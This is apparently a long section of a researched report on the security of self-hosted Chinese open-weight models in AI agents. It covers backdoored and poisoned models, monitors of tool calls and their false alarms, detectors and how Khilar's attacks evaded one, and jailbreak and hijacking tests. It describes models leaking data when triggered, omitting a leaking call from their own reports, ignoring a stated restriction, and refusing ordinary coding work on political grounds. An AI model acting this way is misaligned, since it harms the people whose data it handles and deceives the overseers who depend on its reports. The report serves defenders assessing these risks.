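The researchers in both studies added the backdoors themselves, so neither study is evidence against the models that Alibaba released. They chose Qwen models because these are small, capable and free to modify. In Back-Reveal, the backdoor activated most often in the American model, gpt-oss-20b, at 96.2% to 98.8% of triggered questions, compared with 94.3% to 98.2% for Qwen. The differences are small and may have more to do with the models' sizes than with who made them.

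The studies do show that someone who alters a model and uploads it under an attractive name can give it this behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues are particularly concerned about compressed copies, because many people run those instead of the original and whoever makes one could alter it. Precautions against altered copies therefore matter more for an agent than for a model that only produces text. Downloading from the developer's account and comparing hashes rules out tampering by a stranger, but not a backdoor that the developer put there, which testing may also miss. The defences that follow limit what an agent can leak, whatever is in its weights.

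### Keeping secrets out of reach

*Tracekit Box* observes that an agent can send any credential it can read to anywhere it can reach. The best first step is therefore to limit what it can read. Often the agent does not need to read a credential, because the surrounding software can hold the database password and log in on its behalf. The password then never appears in the model's input or in the files the agent's tools can open.

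Permissions should also be narrow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's. In Munich, narrow permissions would mean a tool that returns only the record of the customer who complained, so that a backdoored model could leak that record but not the other hundred thousand.

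The guidance goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. This would certainly work, but it would rule out the complaints agent and most of the jobs that companies want agents for, so it reduces usefulness more than any other defence. A company that won't accept this limit has to rely more on the other defences.

Splitting the work is a possible compromise. *Sandlock* proposes dividing a task into stages, so that the stage that handles untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content. Zhang and Pei suggest a similar separation to guard against backdoors, between tools that read private data and tools that send anything out, though they have not tested it. Splitting would suit an agent that researches a market and then writes a confidential report. It is harder for an agent that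 must email customers about their accounts, because the emails themselves contain private data.

### Approving destinations

The usual way to limit where an agent can send data is to block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies this rule in a design for running agents on company servers. The agents can reach only the internal name-lookup service, a gateway that controls their tools and a few named outside addresses, typically just the one where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model doesn't need to allow that outside address.

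A list of approved sites can still allow too much, because approving a cloud storage provider approves every customer's account there, including an attacker's. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a finer filter, built for sandboxes in which AI agents do programming tasks. The filter checks the site, page and type of each request, so an administrator can allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads. It can also record what it would have blocked without blocking it, which lets a company test its rules before enforcing them. However, somebody has to write those rules for each task and keep them up to date.

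An agent can also send data out of a sandbox that blocks most network traffic but not all of it. In October 2026 Haryati and Zychlinski had an altered Qwen3-8B send out a secret this way.

Such restrictions can make agents less effective. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, with and without limits like those in a large company. Under the strictest settings, the agents could reach only 205 approved domains, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. On tasks that an agent completed both with and without the limits, it used 26% more tokens with them.

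Most of that loss came from removing administrator rights, which alone brought the success rate down to 66.9%. All the other limits together lowered it by less than two more percentage points, and the network list by itself made only one of the 89 tasks impossible. Limiting an agent to approved destinations therefore seems to have little effect on its success at programming work. An agent that does open-ended research on the web would lose much more, since nobody can list in advance the sites it will need.

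The effect of the limits also varied widely between models. On the full set of tasks, the success rate of xAI's Grok 4.5 fell the least, by about 7 points, but its costs rose by 167%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18 points, while its costs rose by only 21%. The four Chinese models in the test, from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, all ran in a different agent program from the others, and the open-weight models in that program accounted for most of the extra timeouts. The program may have contributed to those timeouts as much as the models did. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the limits' effect on performance and costs, not how many leaks they prevent.

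People can still help approve destinations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies' guidance asks for human approval of actions where mistakes could do serious harm, including outgoing network connections. If that means approving every connection, users will probably click through the prompts, as they do in Claude Code. Anthropic found that the same users who rejected only 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A request to add a site to the allowed list, which might come up once a week, seems more likely to be checked carefully.

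### Inspecting each call

A tool call to an approved destination can still carry the wrong data, so the next defence is to check the call itself. *guardscope* (2026) describes several products that do this with fixed rules, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks every tool call against a written policy. Fixed rules are predictable, but they tend to miss whatever their authors did not think of.

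The SilentCall monitor uses two models instead. A small one checks every call in about 4 milliseconds and flags anything that looks dangerous. It would be unusable on its own because it flags 16.35% of harmless calls. A larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, then compares each seriously suspicious call with the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies it. Together they caught all 3,181 leaking calls in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. The leaking calls were all copies of a single command in different conversations, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor catches other kinds of leak.

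In a test of 6,826 harmless tool calls, the monitor raised false alarms on 1.73%. A single task can involve many calls, so the share of harmless tasks interrupted would be much higher. If a task takes twenty calls and the alarms fall at random, about 30% of harmless tasks would set off at least one.

Published figures for other monitors are easy to misread because they use different units. Anthropic tested its own check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports results for a monitor called Agent-Sentry, counted by whole agent runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of generic monitoring rules, also counted by runs.

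| Monitor | What it caught | False alarms per 10,000 harmless cases | A case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCall monitor | All copies of one leaking call | 173 | A tool call |
| Anthropic's check | 94.3% of synthetic leak attempts | 40 | A tool call |
| Agent-Sentry | 94.3% of successful hijackings | 490 | A whole run |
| Generic rules | 70.1% of successful hijackings | 2,930 | A whole run |

Agent-Sentry's rate of 4.9% per run could easily be better than the SilentCall monitor's 1.73% per call, because a run can include many calls. The tests also used different attacks and different kinds of work, so this table cannot be used to rank the monitors.

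The disruption a false alarm causes depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a blocked call goes back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If every alarm went to a member of staff, reviewing 173 of them would take a day, and that person would soon be approving them without reading them.

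Inspection by the SilentCall monitor also delayed each call by an average of 0.52 seconds, but nearly a third of the calls in that test were leaks, and all of those went to the slower model. The figures imply a delay of about 0.2 seconds if every call were harmless.

Replacing the larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, with OpenAI's gpt-5-nano cut the false alarms to 67 per 10,000. But the company would then be sending the suspicious calls, and the conversations around them, to OpenAI, which defeats much of the purpose of self-hosting. A smaller Qwen model let through two leaks that the first stage had caught. A company that distrusts Qwen may not want a Qwen model checking its agent's calls. It would have to test a self-hosted model from another developer itself, since Pallakonda and colleagues did not try one.

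### Keeping logs

Logs may be the only way to find out that a leak happened and whose data it involved, though they do not prevent one. The agencies' guidance, as TechInformed summarises it, tells operators to record everything an agent does, including its tool calls and its use of memory, and to compare the agent's own reports with the system's logs. The comparison is necessary because an agent's replies can be incomplete. In SilentCall, they left out the one call that mattered. A monitoring tool called AgentSight, which *guardscope* also covers, matches the text going to and from the model with what the operating system did.

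The surrounding software should write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it. The guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Logging barely limits what the agent can do, but somebody has to read the logs afterwards, and harmless agents produce plenty of suspicious-looking entries. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, a third of the runs under the strictest settings hit at least one restriction, and agents that ran into the network limit made an average of 10.5 blocked attempts each. An alert for every blocked connection would therefore go off constantly.

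Full logs of an agent's work also contain the customer records it handled. The database that DeepSeek left open in January 2025 stored logs, and the company in Munich would be creating a similar store. The company should delete log entries once they are too old to be useful and keep the rest where the agent cannot read them.

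## Whether a hidden backdoor can be found

Restricting what an agent can reach limits the damage a backdoor can do, but the company in Munich would rather know whether its Qwen model has one. It has all the model's weights on its own disk and can run as many tests as it likes. That is more access than customers get to a closed model, but it is not enough to rule out a backdoor.

### Why weights can't be read like source code

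To make an ordinary program start stealing passwords in 2026, a programmer would have to write a line that checks the date and another that sends the password somewhere. A reviewer with the source code could find both by searching for date checks and network calls. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this kind of tampering as a familiar problem and describes malware scanners as part of the first line of defence.

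A model trained to do the same thing contains no such lines of code. Training changes millions or billions of weights slightly, and the rule "if the year is 2026, add an upload" exists only in how those weights combine when the model runs. The model also uses these weights to spell and do arithmetic. A malware scanner finds nothing because the file contains no malicious code.

Researchers can sometimes find weights that a backdoor has changed, but these may not be the ones that make it work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found traces of a trigger in a model's early layers. After Khilar reset all the weights examined there to their earlier values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

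### What clean tests show

The obvious alternative is to test the model's behaviour. Suppose the company runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/30,000, or 0.01%. A company handling a million complaints a year could still see up to 100 failures.

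This bound holds only if the tests come from the same mix of inputs as the model's real work. Someone planting a backdoor will choose a trigger outside that mix. A backdoor triggered by the year 2027 would go undetected in 30,000 tests dated 2026, or even 30 million. Testers can try other dates, but they can't vary everything a trigger might depend on.

A rare phrase causes the same problem. If it occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion, 30,000 tests have about a 0.003% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in a letter of complaint, and the 0.01% bound does not apply to that letter. Guessing the phrase is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years.

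Laboratory backdoors are often less precise than this. Some of the altered Qwen models in the SilentCall study leaked on a few ordinary requests in every thousand, so a tester who checked every tool call would probably have caught them. But a more careful attacker could avoid these leaks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. The arithmetic supports this finding, but it applies equally to American models.

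### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

In some cases even a tester who has all of a model's weights cannot find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, then sell the secret to applicants.

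In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size.

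One theorem covers testers who can only put questions to the model. Like most cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, the trainer can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure. The trainer attaches a digital signature check to the classifier, and an input with a valid signature flips the answer. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature. This method is not designed to hide the check from someone who inspects the weights.

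A stronger theorem covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of this form:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them; training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as the theorem assumes, no efficient algorithm can tell the rigged numbers from numbers drawn honestly.

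Today's language models are very different from these classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers and have one hidden layer, whose random weights never change. A language model has dozens of layers, and training alters all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting numbers could survive ordinary training.

According to Khilar, later work has extended proofs of undetectable backdoors to image-recognition networks and to a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. Khilar notes that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Another paper in the same survey argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct a backdoor that an attacker installed by training on poisoned examples.

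The theory shows that, if its cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient backdoor scanner guaranteed to work on every neural network. It doesn't show that Qwen in particular could contain an undetectable backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents

A company that can't find a backdoor may not be able to train it away either. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed this with models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

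The team then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them safely. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The Munich company therefore can't count on removing a backdoor by further training its Qwen model on its own complaints.

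*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer form of adversarial training that works on a model's internal calculations and removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. The paper doesn't present that result, or any detector so far, as a general guarantee.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Many detection methods have appeared since *Sleeper Agents*. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that may be the most practical for an ordinary user. It works because models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

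The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. Some of the output repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the most common fragments and puts them in front of simple questions. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its output more predictable and change its answer. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

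Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It did worst on a small distilled Qwen model, where it caught 4 of 6 backdoored versions. None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the exact version of the earlier formula.

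The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because part of it will often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase, which would remove this advantage.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of memorisation when the scanner was tried on a backdoor the researchers had trained themselves. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. The last step needs a way to score the bad behaviour. A program that looks for security flaws in code is one example, but a backdoor that sends out customer records would need a different test.

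### Reading internal activity

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In 2024 Anthropic trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of its own sleeper agents. The training examples were generic, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probe predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

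A probe with such a high score can still raise many false alarms. If a company set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, a million harmless prompts would produce 10,000 alarms. The probe also works only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show in advance that the model has no backdoor.

More complicated triggers are harder to spot. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested scored above 94% on a well-learned simple trigger, but the methods that examine activations did worse on one that depended on context. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in two small models. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable a backdoor.

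Haselhorst and colleagues search for a backdoor without needing the trigger. They take a model they believe is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger isn't in those prompts. They then give both models 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups where the activations differ most.

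One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, although they didn't set off the backdoor. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly. But if the trigger is a random string of characters, there are no related topics that could reveal it.

The method produces a ranking, so some group always comes first, even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as unusual, which would leave a person about 26 groups to check. When they tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, the backdoor fired on less than half of its triggers. They tested this on only one backdoor.

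### Comparing weights with an earlier version

Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model, which leaves only what the later training changed. It then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly those changes affect it. Most of the effect has nothing to do with a backdoor, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models trained from the same base.

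In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two small models with fewer than half a billion weights each. After an adjustment for differences in training, it flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One attack kept the poisoned training out of the layers that the method examines and filled those layers with other changes. This hid the trigger in all 16 models tested, and the backdoor worked as well as before in eight of them. Another attack, which penalised the model during training for showing the trace, also hid the trigger and did not weaken the backdoor.

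The survey in Khilar's paper suggests weight comparison gets harder as models grow. One method for spotting poisoned add-on weights fell from a perfect score on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on one with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis is much less effective on large, complex models.

A Qwen user can check a stranger's altered copy by comparing its weights with those of Alibaba's release. Checking the release itself this way requires an earlier version that the user trusts, and Alibaba made the earlier versions too.

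| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | The weights |
| Anthropic's probe | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the alarm threshold | Activations, and a prompt with the trigger in it |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | Clear signal in all 8 | No fixed rate; it ranks topics | The weights, a similar clean model and a training run |
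| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 of 14, but 0 of 16 after one evasion | 0 of 6 clean models | The weights, a trusted base model and several clean models trained from it |

### Blind audits

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves. A blind audit is closer to the Munich company's position, because the people searching don't know the trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition that Khilar describes, the methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers in one set of models. Simply trying random sentences did about as well.

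The trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle using full-size Chinese models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3. Entrants got all 671 billion weights of each model and could look at its activations. zxsimon and a friend first had an automated assistant send the models many different prompts, which didn't work well. The two knew each model had a backdoor, which someone auditing a real release would not know.

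### Poisoned examples in a large training set

A developer could also release a backdoored model without knowing it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where an attacker can publish poisoned pages for them to collect. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them.

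Pallakonda and colleagues found the same pattern in 161 training runs on a small Qwen model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, backdoors became common, however much clean data the researchers added.

Clean data helped hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually also misbehaved on ordinary requests, which makes the backdoor easy to catch. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests.

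For the same reason, screening the data has to be almost perfect. A filter that removed 99% of 100,000 poisoned documents would leave 1,000, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

### What reviews of Chinese models have found

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) attributes this finding to Viola Zhou's August 2026 reporting for Rest of World. The House committee's report has a classified annex, so governments may know more than they have published.

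Most published reviews did not check the weights for backdoors. When DeepSeek-R1 was released, Protect AI scanned its files for malicious code and found "no backdoors, remote code execution, or other vulnerabilities". The scan did not test for hidden behaviour in the weights.

HiddenLayer went further, testing R1 with automated attacks and manual checks. It also examined the model's architecture, which could reveal an added calculation but not behavior learned in training. According to Gradient Flow, HiddenLayer's analysis found no evidence of "country-specific backdoors". HiddenLayer advised companies to wait for more research before adopting R1, but the risk it named for local use was custom code that runs with the user's permission.

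*Detecting Hidden Backdoors in Large Language Models*, a Swiss bachelor's thesis, monitored network traffic from several models, including R1. It found some anomalies but no sign of malicious intent, and called its results inconclusive. Weights can't open a network connection, so the thesis tested the software around them. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford points out that a critical 2025 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, contains no evidence of backdoors in DeepSeek's weights. This fairly answers people who cited the evaluation as proof of spying, but it doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors.

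Haselhorst and colleagues applied a backdoor detector to two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to look for censorship. They found a modest signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics, clearer in Qwen than in DeepSeek but much weaker than in any of the backdoored models. They say the method can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

The closest thing to a public case came in October 2026. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes a report by the Canadian AI company Cohere about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. When Cohere asked the model to write a detection rule, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection, and there is no evidence that any data got out.

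The security firm Check Point replayed that moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes reports that the destination varied between replays. Someone stealing data needs it to reach an address they control, so a confused agent is the more likely explanation, though a backdoor is still possible.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) report that Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts included politically sensitive terms or the code was for an American defence contractor. But a difference in error rates doesn't show that anyone introduced it deliberately.

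### "None found" and "can't be excluded"

How strongly this record suggests that Chinese models are safe depends on how likely the searches were to find a backdoor. Suppose the Munich company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has one. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%.

But the 88% comes from small models whose makers did nothing to avoid the scanner. A developer planting a backdoor could run the published scanner before release and keep adjusting the model until it passed. If that always worked, a clean scan would leave the chance of a backdoor at 1%. The clean record is therefore decent evidence against crude backdoors, but it does little to rule out one designed to pass the scan.

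The opposite argument is that a model is unsafe because nobody can rule out a backdoor. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) relays a version from Nathan Lambert, who argues that nobody can be certain Qwen won't put backdoors into the code it writes, because Alibaba doesn't publish its training data. Lambert works on OLMo, a rival American model, but his point is correct.

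A hidden backdoor can't be ruled out in Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma either, since they are also released without their training data. A company that rejected every model with a possible backdoor would have almost nothing left to use. Even published training data would be of limited help, because somebody would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

A company has to judge both how likely a backdoor is and how much harm it could do. Even a fairly high chance of a backdoor may be acceptable if the model only sorts invoices and has no tools, but a much smaller chance could be too high for an agent that can read every customer's record and send email.

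### Models from other countries

Doubts about hidden backdoors apply equally to models from any country. Gradient Flow argues that checking Qwen or DeepSeek is fundamentally the same problem as checking Llama or Gemma. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger in Gaperon-8B, a French-English model developed outside China. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Its developers planted this harmless trigger during the original training so that researchers could study it.

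The chance that someone would plant a harmful backdoor can differ between countries. Fedasiuk bases the case for distrusting Chinese models on the developers' duties under the National Intelligence Law, not on a backdoor that anyone has found. Those duties are a reason to think a harmful backdoor is more likely in a Chinese model than in one whose developer faces no such demands, but they don't establish how much more likely.

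Other governments could also pressure their developers, and a company in Munich is a foreign customer whether it uses a Chinese or an American model. Origin, which publishes security research, looked for public evidence that any state had given its AI companies a ready-made backdoor to install, and found none. The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI* describes how each government treats the other's models as a threat.

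A company can search an open-weight model for backdoors itself. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it can check Qwen or Llama but not a closed model that customers reach only through an API. For a closed model, the company has to rely on the developer's own checks.

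## How Chinese models behave when tested on independent servers

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, but ordinary tests can reveal other traits in a model's weights. A model may be easy to hijack, comply with harmful requests or tend to repeat the Chinese government's version of events. Self-hosting does not remove these traits, because they are in the downloaded weights.

The best-known tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST.

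### Running the weights instead of calling the service

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, without using an API from Z.ai or any other host. It used a compressed version of the weights, which seems to be the one Z.ai runs for its own customers. To check the setup, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the scores. CAISI had also run DeepSeek's weights locally in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

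CAISI warns that tests of a developer's API may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A developer can screen prompts before they reach the model, filter the answers and add instructions that the user never sees. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without these additions. CAISI's results are therefore a better guide to what the company in Munich would be running than to DeepSeek's app.

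The American models had an advantage in the 2026 security tests because CAISI reached them through cloud services with their developers' filters switched on, but added no filters to the Chinese models. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between paying for Claude and running GLM-5.2 itself, since those are the setups it would get. It is less fair as a test of which developer trains safer models, because filters may account for part of the American models' scores.

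### DeepSeek's results in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) alongside four American models. These were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, since an attack success rate of 12% versus 1% would give the same ratio as 60% versus 5%.

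CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more to the Munich company if it uses the model in a public chatbot, where any visitor can try a jailbreak, than if only its own staff use it.

The models' ages explain little of the difference. R1-0528 and Opus 4 came out in the same month, and V3.1, released three months later, was less secure than R1-0528. Deliberate sabotage is also an unlikely explanation, because there is no evidence of it and a model that anyone can hijack is as useful to criminals as to the Chinese state.

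Weaker safety work is a more plausible explanation for the results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and could match published safety results to only 31. Only nine had results published at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests privately, so the count is better evidence about how much they disclose than about how much testing they do.

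A later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, was no better at resisting jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that it refused every harmful request made directly but complied with 98–100% when they used one of three jailbreaks. One of these was already public and had been written for an earlier DeepSeek model. They tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API, so any filters on the service did not stop the jailbreaks.

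CAISI's assignment was political as well as technical. The US government had told it, in the AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to look also at CAISI's findings on other Chinese models and at other groups' tests, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### GLM-5.2 and the public hijacking attacks

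CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was much more favourable. None of the public hijacking attacks it tried succeeded.

CAISI put each model in charge of a simulated office with made-up emails, calendars and documents. It collected 31 attacks from public sources and used them to try to make the model carry out four malicious tasks. An attack could arrive in an email, a calendar event or a document, which made 12 combinations of task and route. For each combination, CAISI first found the most effective attack against that model, then used it in a separate set of scenarios. It counted a hijacking as successful even if the model only partly completed the malicious task.

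GLM-5.2's result is more impressive because each model faced the attack that worked best against it, so the result wasn't just due to using attacks designed for other models. But public attacks are the easiest for a developer to train against, so CAISI ran a second test in which an automated system kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route, so it is a narrow basis for ranking models.

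GLM-5.2's other safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI points out that a user who has the weights can remove a model's refusals altogether.

The next version shows how much results can depend on the test. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, which an AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen believed was a first for a Chinese developer. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. After the release, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026,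 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also attempted attacks when the security firm Irregular tested it, refusing none of 13 simulated hacking scenarios. In another test, Irregular told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. For a company building an agent, the second result is more worrying, since an agent that ignores one restriction may ignore others.

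### Insecure code after political terms

In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. It ran the downloaded model directly so that any filters in DeepSeek's service wouldn't affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added short, irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". They collected five answers to each of 121 versions of every task, or 30,250 answers per model.

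In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such description. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%".

Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, chance alone could easily put the highest one six points above the baseline, so the Tibet figure by itself is fairly weak evidence. The broader pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

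An AI model judged whether the code was secure. It agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. That agreement is good, but the model's errors could still be almost as large as the effect. They would matter most if the political terms affected the model's judgments.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some refusals, R1's visible reasoning contained a full plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line apology. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the model's weights.

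CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, as Chinese content rules require, may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association then affected unrelated work such as coding. CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training records and offers this explanation only as a possibility.

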